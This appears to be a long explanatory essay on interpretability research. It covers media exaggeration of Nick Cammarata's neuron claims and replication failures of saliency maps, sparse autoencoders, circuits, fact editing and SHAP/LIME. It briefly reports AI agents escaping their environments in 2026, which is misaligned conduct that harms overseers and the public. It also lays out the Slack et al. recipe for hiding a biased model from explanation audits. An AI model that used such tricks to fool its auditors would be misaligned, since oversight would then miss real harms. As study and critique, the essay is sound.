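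Much of the field had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Cammarata helped convince people of this explanation as a co-author of *Zoom In*, a 2020 article in Distill. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence.

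The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) described the new evidence in some detail the next day, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. To see what a neuron detects, researchers generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these generated images, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. They concluded that it responds to V shapes, such as a fox's face or the spray from a fireboat, and that round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

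The team also tested superposition more directly by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of space, those ten neurons should have been hard to interpret. According to Leiphone, each was still easy to interpret but responded to a broader range of features. For example, one neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is decent evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, but curves are a fairly easy case because they belong to an obvious broader category.

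Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. But a patient person can link almost any two things by a chain like this, and Leiphone's example of a neuron that spreads from yellow flowers to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli does little to ease that worry. The best reply is that Cammarata can now watch neurons grow during training. Others can check whether the links appear in the right order, which they would have no reason to do if someone had invented the chain afterwards.

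The essay's two main percentages describe different models. The first, 99–100%, is the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 after changes to its architecture. The researchers had found almost no such neurons in that layer of the original model. The second comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count "poles", the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of a neuron's activation, because each end can have its own meaning. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

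A footnote explains why the 90% figure is only rough. Qwen's neuron for Donald Trump also activates, more weakly, on MAGA hats and people around him, which an auditor could count as one job or several. The tool can also make a neuron look messier than it is. It judged activations only by the preceding text, so it missed that a Titanic neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He tried leaving the overall number out, but put it back because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number".

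In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the difference between 1.7% and 90% comes from better understanding.

Both percentages also mainly measure what neurons respond to, so they are evidence of correlation. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, that doesn't show that the model uses it to answer a question about ships. Showing that anyone could build a reliable lie detector from such neurons would require even more evidence.

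### From one layer to all of AI

The headline of Gao Yunyi's (高允毅) Leiphone article translates roughly as "Overturning everything! Nick Cammarata's long essay declares that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible." The 99% comes from the last layer of an image model, but a reader would naturally assume it describes AI in general, including chatbots. The figure for a chatbot-style model was 90%, with the footnote attached. Sina, a large Chinese portal, reposted the article within minutes under the same headline.

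Several paragraphs down, the article itself correctly says that the 99–100% applies to the last layer of the vision models the team tested. But it opens with a line about a "large model" putting cats and cars in the same class. In Chinese, that term usually means a system like ChatGPT, while InceptionV1 is a small image classifier. A reader who knew neither model would be unlikely to notice the switch.

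*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes Cammarata in its full headline as the researcher who "Helped Prove AI Was a Tangled Black Box". Nobody had proved this. The earlier work offered superposition as an explanation for some puzzling neurons, and the new essay mainly argues that this explanation was wrong. Calling the earlier work a proof makes the reversal sound more dramatic and gives Cammarata's new view some of the authority of a result that never existed. The photo caption also describes the essay's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B as "fresh".

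MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and published its article on 19 October under a headline about "the explosive claim that's upended the AI world". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary posted the same day on the news site Newsroom America, was much calmer. Its headline mentioned only a researcher's claim that AI models "May Be Easier to Understand", and the summary gave three critics a paragraph of their own. It left out both percentages, which was probably safest in a short summary, but its readers couldn't tell that the claim rested mostly on an image model and a preliminary audit.

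The next day the same site published *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Its source note lists only the site's own earlier summary, but the article also retells stories about batteries and voting machines that aren't in that summary. Nearly every sentence of the earlier summary credits MIT Technology Review. The new article drops many of these credits, so the critics seem to be talking to the site directly. The content hardly changed, but a third-hand account now looked like original reporting, and someone who found both pages could easily count them as two sources.

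| Version | The claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's main text | 99–100% of neurons in one layer of a modified image model; about 90% of poles in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B | |
| Leiphone's headline | AI is not a black box, and 99% of neurons are clear | The layer and the type of model are missing |
| IBTimes UK's headline | Networks are "already clean", according to someone who helped prove the opposite | An old hypothesis has become a proof |
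| *Media Monitor*'s headline | AI models may be easier to understand | The hedge survived, but the numbers did not |

Journalists are only partly to blame. The essay's title is unhedged, and its subtitle contains the claim that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". Cammarata wrote many careful sentences, but people were most likely to repeat the title and subtitle.

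Some enthusiasts went further than the press. Leiphone reports that an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science and said that AI alignment could at last become a normal science. Cammarata had used "normal science" to describe the study of neurons and circuits. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, which would take much more than a good description of their parts.

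### What the critics objected to

*Media Monitor* reports three objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

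None of them is hostile to interpretability. Nanda and Hilton both work on understanding neural networks, and Potts has defended the field. In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he calls dismissing the field outright ill-considered and recommends going "claim by claim".

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could label most neurons correctly without being able to explain how they combine to produce an answer. Hilton's figure is presumably a rough guess, since there is no agreed unit for how much of a model is understood. Even a small unexplained share can matter. If 3% of the neurons in a million-neuron model were unexplained, a safety auditor would have no reason to assume those 30,000 neurons were harmless.

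Cammarata conceded much of this in his reply. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. That last question seems to me the most important for safety products, because probes read whole activations, not single neurons. If a model represents deception as a combination of thousands of neurons, each with a harmless function of its own, then a perfect list of those functions might not include deception.

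He and his colleagues also said they would soon publish technical results on modern language models. According to the essay, a companion paper will cover Kimi K3, a much larger model than Qwen3-32B, in more detail. Anyone with enough computing power can already download Qwen and test the claim about it. One useful test would be to apply the control from the dead-salmon paper, by running the same audit on a copy of Qwen with random weights and counting how many of its neurons also seem to have one main job.

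The critics' views also changed as the press repeated them. IBTimes UK reports Nanda as saying that the claim "stretches 'readable' too far", and its online description adds that the dispute is "splitting the field". IBTimes UK may have drawn on different remarks than MIT Technology Review did. Still, "interesting, but not a significant update" is a mild verdict, and someone who had read only that the field was split would expect a much angrier argument.

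### What investors and buyers hear

Investors' pages about Goodfire contain stronger claims and fewer caveats than most of the press coverage. This is normal, since venture capital firms aren't trying to write balanced reviews of their investments. The pages matter because customers and journalists read them too.

Randy Glein, Kevin Tu and Maxim Sirenko of the investment firm DFJ Growth write that once a model's mechanisms are visible, "they can be monitored, tuned, or removed". Each of these is a separate claim about detection or causation, and someone who can see a mechanism may still fail to remove it. The firm's examples include new biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease and efficient model tuning in financial services. This work may be excellent, but finding a biomarker is little evidence that Goodfire could remove deception from a chatbot.

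Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page for a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho, mentions "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Goodfire's own researcher now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation in the standard examples, and that people can study networks without untangling them first. It's healthy for a research company to change its mind, or to employ people who disagree. But the two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a buyer who met only one of them would come away with a very different idea of what the company had discovered. (Later tests gave other reasons to doubt SAEs.)

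Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, argues for interpretability by pointing to the cost of AI failures. Its example is Google, which lost over $100 billion in market value in 2023 after its chatbot Bard gave incorrect information. This shows that mistakes can be expensive, but not that an interpretability tool would have caught this one, which ordinary fact-checking could have caught.

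By 2026 there was plenty of demand for interpretability. *Goodfire vs OpenAI*, a web page comparing the two companies, reports that Goodfire raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Over the summer, AI agents built by leading firms broke out of their intended environments and caused trouble on the internet. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* describes OpenAI staff scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. During that time, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

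These talks about a possible acquisition or partnership began before Cammarata's essay came out, so the essay can't have started them, but his research did play some part. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, a newsletter from the same outlet, reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the discussions.

An offer like this is an endorsement of a kind, though it is weak evidence about any particular claim. OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers and would hardly consider paying $5 billion without some idea of what it was getting. But it might want the team, the tools or an advantage over a competitor such as Anthropic, which had already invested in Goodfire. The price is therefore almost no evidence about whether 90% is the right number for Qwen's neurons.

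The coverage of the talks also includes a small example of a lost qualification. The Information's summary refers to technology that "aims to figure out" why models behave as they do, but its headline describes a start-up that "decodes" how AI thinks. Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business news service, kept the equivalent of "aims to" on 16 November, even though it reduced the story to two sentences.

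### "Resolved": the claim reaches Parliament

The most striking overstatement came in 2023, three years before Cammarata's essay, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence to a House of Lords committee examining large language models. The firm noted that advocates of AI safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI. It asserted that recent advances had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models.

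This was false in 2023, and Cammarata's critics don't think it is true now. It also combines two claims. The first is that researchers can explain how these models work. The second, about integrity, is an assurance claim, and it wouldn't follow from the first because a perfect explanation of a model could show that the model is dangerous.

A misreading like this can do more harm in a policy submission than in a headline. Lawmakers deciding whether to require safety tests may rely partly on what the industry tells them, and they can't be expected to distinguish a promising paper from a solved problem.

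Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought interpretability researchers bore some responsibility. In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which used SAEs to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. In a critique published the same day, Casper praised the experiments but questioned how Anthropic was promoting the research. He worried that "safety washing" might explain the company's approach better than practical safety work did.

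Casper had made ten predictions about the paper about two weeks earlier, each with a probability, and judged that it fulfilled three of them. He had expected it to fulfill about 3.74, so he scored it −0.74, the number fulfilled minus the number expected. This was a modest disappointment, and a reader who saw only the phrase "safety washing" might have guessed that it was much larger.

Casper's more substantial complaint was that Anthropic kept presenting impressive hand-picked examples without showing that its tools beat other methods on practical tasks. For instance, the team did not compare the paper's demonstrations of steering Claude with a baseline, or start with a fixed list of edits it had to make. Casper also objected to sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". An expert may take this to mean that many of the features look interpretable,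 but a policymaker could easily take it to mean that large models are now interpretable.

Anthropic's defenders replied that the company had been clear about the limits of the research. The paper's section on the difficulty of evaluating SAEs includes the caveat that "it's unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". Chris Olah, who led the research, told the New York Times that many challenges remained, though "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". On this view, only Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for the mistake in the Lords submission. Others thought Casper undervalued the work, since it mattered whether SAEs could be used on large models at all, and few people outside Anthropic could have run that experiment.

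Casper accepted that the researchers had listed the remaining work well, but asked where the public's misconception came from, if not from sentences like theirs. He suggested that researchers write with hostile or careless readers in mind, and conceded that this was an annoying thing to ask.

I think the defenders are right about the submission. It came before the May 2024 paper, so that paper can't have caused it, and nothing in Anthropic's earlier work justified the word "resolved". But Casper's advice is still good. A researcher can easily add "in one model" or "preliminary" to the sentence that everyone will quote, and otherwise has to rely on strangers to read the limitations section.

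### How much of the exaggeration starts at the source?

Research on health news supports this advice. In a 2014 study in the BMJ, a medical journal, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the paper, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from animal research.

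| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the press release had it | News with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were far more likely to contain exaggeration when the press release already did. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases were the cause. Press officers and journalists may exaggerate some of the same findings independently. But journalists often work from press releases under time pressure, so copying is a very plausible explanation. The researchers also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

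The Goodfire case is similar. Generalizing from one layer of an image model to AI in general is much like generalizing from mice to people, and a boldly titled essay on a company's website serves the same purpose as a press release. Some headlines repeated the essay's title almost word for word.

These percentages don't apply to interpretability, though. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration against a peer-reviewed paper that was usually more careful than the press release. Cammarata's essay was both the original publication and the publicity, so there was no separate paper to compare it with. University press offices in 2011 also differ from a start-up that hopes to sell what its researchers find. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent count for interpretability, though one covering a few hundred papers, company posts and news stories would be feasible.

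### Could the attention pay for better tests?

There is a good case for not worrying much about exaggerated claims. They attract critics. Within days of the essay, prominent researchers had told a large audience what they thought was wrong with it, which rarely happens to a cautious paper. Bold claims also attract funding, which interpretability needs because training SAEs on large models and auditing millions of neurons takes a lot of computing power. Casper's critics made a version of this argument when they said that eye-catching results build excitement for the field. A company such as OpenAI could also test Goodfire's methods on its own closed models, which outsiders can't do.

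I find this only partly convincing, because money raised on a claim isn't necessarily spent on checking it. A start-up's investors want products and new results, and they don't want to see a failed test of its main method published. A potential buyer would want to test the technology before spending $5 billion, but has no reason to share the results with a hospital or bank considering the same tools.

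Cost doesn't always prevent testing. Denamganaï's test of natural language autoencoders was cheap, and it happened because Anthropic had released the weights and someone outside the company cared enough to run it. If Goodfire's investors wanted to use the attention to get the missing tests done, they could set aside a small part of their money for outside groups to run them and promise in advance to publish the results, whatever they were.

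The correction also has to reach the people who heard the original claim. Researchers who follow these arguments will have seen Nanda's and Hilton's objections and will adjust. Most people who saw a headline about 99% of neurons on a Chinese finance portal won't see the objections, and neither will a committee that has already finished taking evidence.

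## Which interpretability results failed when they were checked?

Many of the field's best-known methods were eventually tested, and several did badly. Very few of these failed to replicate. More often, a second team easily reproduced the original output but found that it didn't mean what people had thought. For example, a method that produces a convincing explanation of a trained network might produce an equally convincing one for a network with random weights. This distinction matters to buyers because a seller can truthfully say that several teams have replicated a result, even if the result is no reason to buy the product.

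### Convincing explanations of random networks

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image model's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This ruins the classifier, but some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, kept producing almost the same maps. For a photo of a bird, they still outlined the bird. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model, gives similar results.

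Other methods, such as plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Alexander Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that the test is somewhat unfair, because randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. A strongly active part of a lower layer will probably still contribute a lot to the output, so even a faithful map shouldn't change completely. That is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but a map that hardly changes can't reveal much about the layers that make the final decision.

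Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later ran into the same problem. Researchers usually check an SAE's feature labels by having a language model use each label to predict where else the feature will activate. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped make SAEs popular by reporting higher scores for their features than for several alternatives. The paper also checked that the scores didn't depend on using only the texts that activated each feature most.

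Heap, Lawson and colleagues added the random-network control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They copied open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the copies' trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the real models and on the random copies, which can't write a sentence, and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores for the real model and its random copy overlapped. The scoring method could detect nonsense, since scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed the real model fresh noise in place of each word.

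One possible explanation is that a random network scrambles text without erasing its structure, as with the film-review probe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The network scrambles a rare word such as "serendipitous" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word, and a label naming that word will predict very well when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy models but left the question open.

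Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the random copies, features tended to activate on one or a few tokens, however deep the layer. In the trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from a trained model. They first called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to fault the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Earlier tests on one-layer language models and on models that play chess had found clear differences between trained and random networks, and in Heap's experiments the gap was wider for small models. That is a little worrying, because the commercial models people most want to understand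 are large.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a direction in activation space for each feature. In the main comparison, each direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point throughout training. This restriction made surprisingly little difference.

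| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Close" is fairly generous here, though, because the rule only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a direction can meet that while training determines where up to 60% of its length points. When the researchers kept the directions completely fixed, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Training the directions clearly has an effect, but the standard tests aren't very good at measuring it.

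Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features in advance. They invented 3,200 features, created artificial activations by adding a few of them together at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on the results. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally pass for decent reconstruction. But three of the four kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Missing rare features is a problem for safety teams, because they are likely to be looking for something rare. The researchers nevertheless describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

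Probes on trained models can fail this control too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares them with probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer.

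One well-known claim that held up was Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's report that language models represent where places are, based on probes that could read a place's latitude and longitude from the activations. In Pythia-160M, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates using only the initial representations of the place names. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the end of the network, the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be chance. The model does learn some geography in its layers, but less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

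### SAEs against cheaper methods

A method can pass every control and still not be worth using. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team had put a lot of effort into SAEs and had publicly released a large set of them, so it had reason to want a better result.

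The researchers trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training, and saved other jailbreaks for the final test. They expected SAEs to help with these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable features should pick up fewer of them.

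The ordinary probe did better than the SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations as reconstructed by the SAE. It did worse on new prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority.

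In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 datasets, with tasks that included spotting front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. They also made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs, using very few examples, imbalanced classes or wrong labels. To keep the comparison fair, they selected whichever method did best on validation data and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results. On average it didn't, and SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets.

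In one of their examples, a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms picked out the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words and not to the idea. The label wasn't exactly wrong, but a customer who relied on it would have expected too much. Another feature was wrongly labelled as detecting the names of researchers and scientific authors, when it was very good at detecting places in Italy.

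The study also contains this section's closest case to a failed replication. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues didn't find. But Anthropic had used a single dataset that the other team couldn't obtain, and it may be one of the few on which SAE probes do better. The choice of baseline could also explain part of the difference. Anthropic's SAE probes combined information from all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni's team did the same, SAE probes outperformed ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. That figure dropped to 8.7% when the team also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens.

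The same thing had happened to the team's own findings. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier. To their credit, they kept improving the baselines after they had encouraging results to publish.

SAEs had a similar problem with steering, which Goodfire's Ember offered developers. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways to make Gemma models bring a chosen concept into their answers while still following instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs weren't competitive. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and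 Yonatan Belinkov got two to three times better steering from SAEs by discarding features that had little effect on the output, so part of the problem was a poor choice of features. A developer thinking of paying for steering should still try a prompt first, since it costs almost nothing.

Some researchers thought the probing tests were a poor way to judge SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise. The experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and Marks had never seen a strong reason to expect that. He thought a fairer test would have people read the feature labels and remove the features that shouldn't matter. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that probing was only one of several disappointments, and that "if SAEs are awesome, it really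 should not be this hard" to find good uses for them.

Marks is probably right that a perfect SAE could lose this comparison, but for catching harmful prompts today, the ordinary probe works better and takes less compute. Marks also argued that a probe shouldn't count as interpretability if someone uses it only to classify texts and never looks at what it has learned. That is a bigger problem for some sellers than for SAE researchers. By that standard, some products sold as interpretability are ordinary classifiers that take a model's activations as input, though they may still be good products.

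### Different circuits from the same model

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. To find the circuit, researchers estimate how much each connection affects the answer, average these estimates over many example sentences and keep the connections with the largest effects. Papers usually present the result as *the* circuit for the behaviour.

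Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. For three standard tasks and three small models, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. For comparison, two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, would score 14/26, or about 0.54.

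Changing the method could matter much more than changing the data. For the task about years, two versions of the same search on a Llama model found circuits with 10 and 28 connections and an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.19, so a researcher who tried only one version would have had no sign of a problem.

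Some of this instability comes from noisy approximations, which most researchers use because measuring the exact effect of every connection is slow. But even the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 typically varied from one sentence to the next by about half its average size. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, the average overlap was 0.80, the level they tentatively suggest a circuit should reach under resampling before anyone calls it stable. Their index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with low overlap could still have a stable core. The larger models they tested were less stable than GPT-2, but the largest had only about a billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how stable circuits are in commercial models.

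More data wouldn't always show which circuit is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on whenever at least one of them is on. Either component alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so a team that deletes B and a team that deletes A can report different circuits, and both circuits pass the usual test however many examples the teams collect. Forcing A on while the input is off does help, because the output comes on, which the circuit containing only B can't explain. In this example the full answer includes both components, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will reveal all the alternatives.

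SAEs are unstable too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that changing only the random numbers that training starts from changes many of the features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from the same part of Llama 3 8B, had only about 30% of their features in common. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations but not a complete list of the concepts the model uses. This matters for any audit that relies on not finding something, because a second SAE might contain a deception feature that the first one lacked.

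### Finding a fact and editing it

Sometimes a finding is solid and the mistake comes afterwards. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a way to locate facts inside a language model. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the words "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations at one place in the network at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The places that mattered most were often in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject. The researchers edited the weights there to replace the old fact with a new one, and the edits worked well.

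*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found, across many individual facts, essentially no relationship between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked. This cast doubt on the natural conclusion that the edits worked because tracing had found the right place. Knowing which layers were generally easy to edit was a far better guide to where to edit than tracing the particular fact. The paper also tested other kinds of editing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped with one of them, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor of success.

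Both of the original results still hold. Tracing shows where restoring an activation restores the answer, and the edits change the answer. But finding a fact and changing it are different tasks, and an edit can work somewhere other than where the fact is stored. A company that offers to edit its customers' models therefore has to test each edit, because a map of where a fact is stored isn't evidence that the edit will work.

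Those tests also have to cover everything else the model does. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening the SAE features involved in refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns. This supports the claim that the features affect refusal. But the same change made the model worse at a range of ordinary tasks, even when the input was safe, so few companies would want to sell it.

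### How to hide a biased model from SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are much more widely used than SAEs. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, computes SHAP scores for customers' models. Vendors offer explanations like these for credit and hiring decisions, where a rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected and a regulator may want to know whether race or gender was a factor.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gender, and it gives one applicant a score of 0.8 when the average applicant gets 0.5. SHAP calculates gender's contribution by measuring how the score changes when the model receives the applicant's real gender, first with income unknown and then with it known, and averaging the two changes. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 both times, SHAP correctly gives gender all 0.3 of the credit and income none.

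SHAP's weak point is how it treats a field as "unknown". The model can't run with an empty field, so the usual version of SHAP fills it with values from other applicants. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the application, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Both methods therefore run the model on made-up applicants, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

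Dylan Slack and colleagues used this to build a biased model with innocent-looking explanations, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Anyone with a little machine-learning experience could follow their recipe:

1. Build the biased model. In their credit example, it made its decisions purely by gender.
2. Take real applications, make altered copies of them in the way LIME or SHAP would, and train a classifier to tell the two apart.
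3. Build a harmless model that uses an unobjectionable field, such as loan payments as a share of income.
4. Send every application that looks real to the biased model, and everything else to the harmless one.

If f is the biased model and g the harmless one, the combined model is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and g(x) otherwise.

Real applicants get the biased decision, but the explanation method mostly tests the harmless model, so it attributes the decision to loan payments. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked in much the same way, with software that detected an emissions test and reduced exhaust pollution until the test ended.

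Slack's team also tried this on COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants, with a model whose predictions for real defendants depended only on race. In LIME's explanations, the top-ranked field was a meaningless one that the researchers had added. The attack worked less well on SHAP, but SHAP still often ranked a harmless field first. As with the other failures, LIME and SHAP worked as designed. They summarised how the model responded to the inputs they gave it, but the attack ensured that those responses didn't show how the model treated real people.

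Defences have improved since then. Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja showed that generating more realistic altered copies makes the attack much harder, because the hidden classifier can't recognise them as easily. Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer developed a way to detect models that treat altered copies differently. But in 2023 Gabriel Laberge and colleagues manipulated the comparison group instead of the model. SHAP explains a decision relative to a sample of other applicants, so a company can choose a sample that makes gender look much less important but still looks random enough to pass an auditor's statistical checks.

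These attacks require a dishonest company, and most lenders presumably aren't trying to hide anything, but SHAP can fail honest users too. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than guessing on certain questions about how a model behaves. One such question, which a rejected applicant would want answered, is whether a small increase in income would raise their score. The lender can easily find out without SHAP by raising the income slightly and running the model again.

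An auditor who can run the model can test for discrimination by changing only the gender on real applications and counting how many decisions change. Most of the edited applications would still look real, so Slack's model would use its biased half on them and the test would reveal the bias. This simple test wouldn't catch a model that infers gender from other fields, such as occupation. But it directly measures whether gender affects decisions, which an explanation supplied by the company doesn't.

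### What held up

The best argument for SAEs is that they can suggest things nobody thought to look for. While preparing the DeepMind experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting them. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. SAEs therefore helped clean the data on which the ordinary probe beat them, but the final scores don't measure that contribution.

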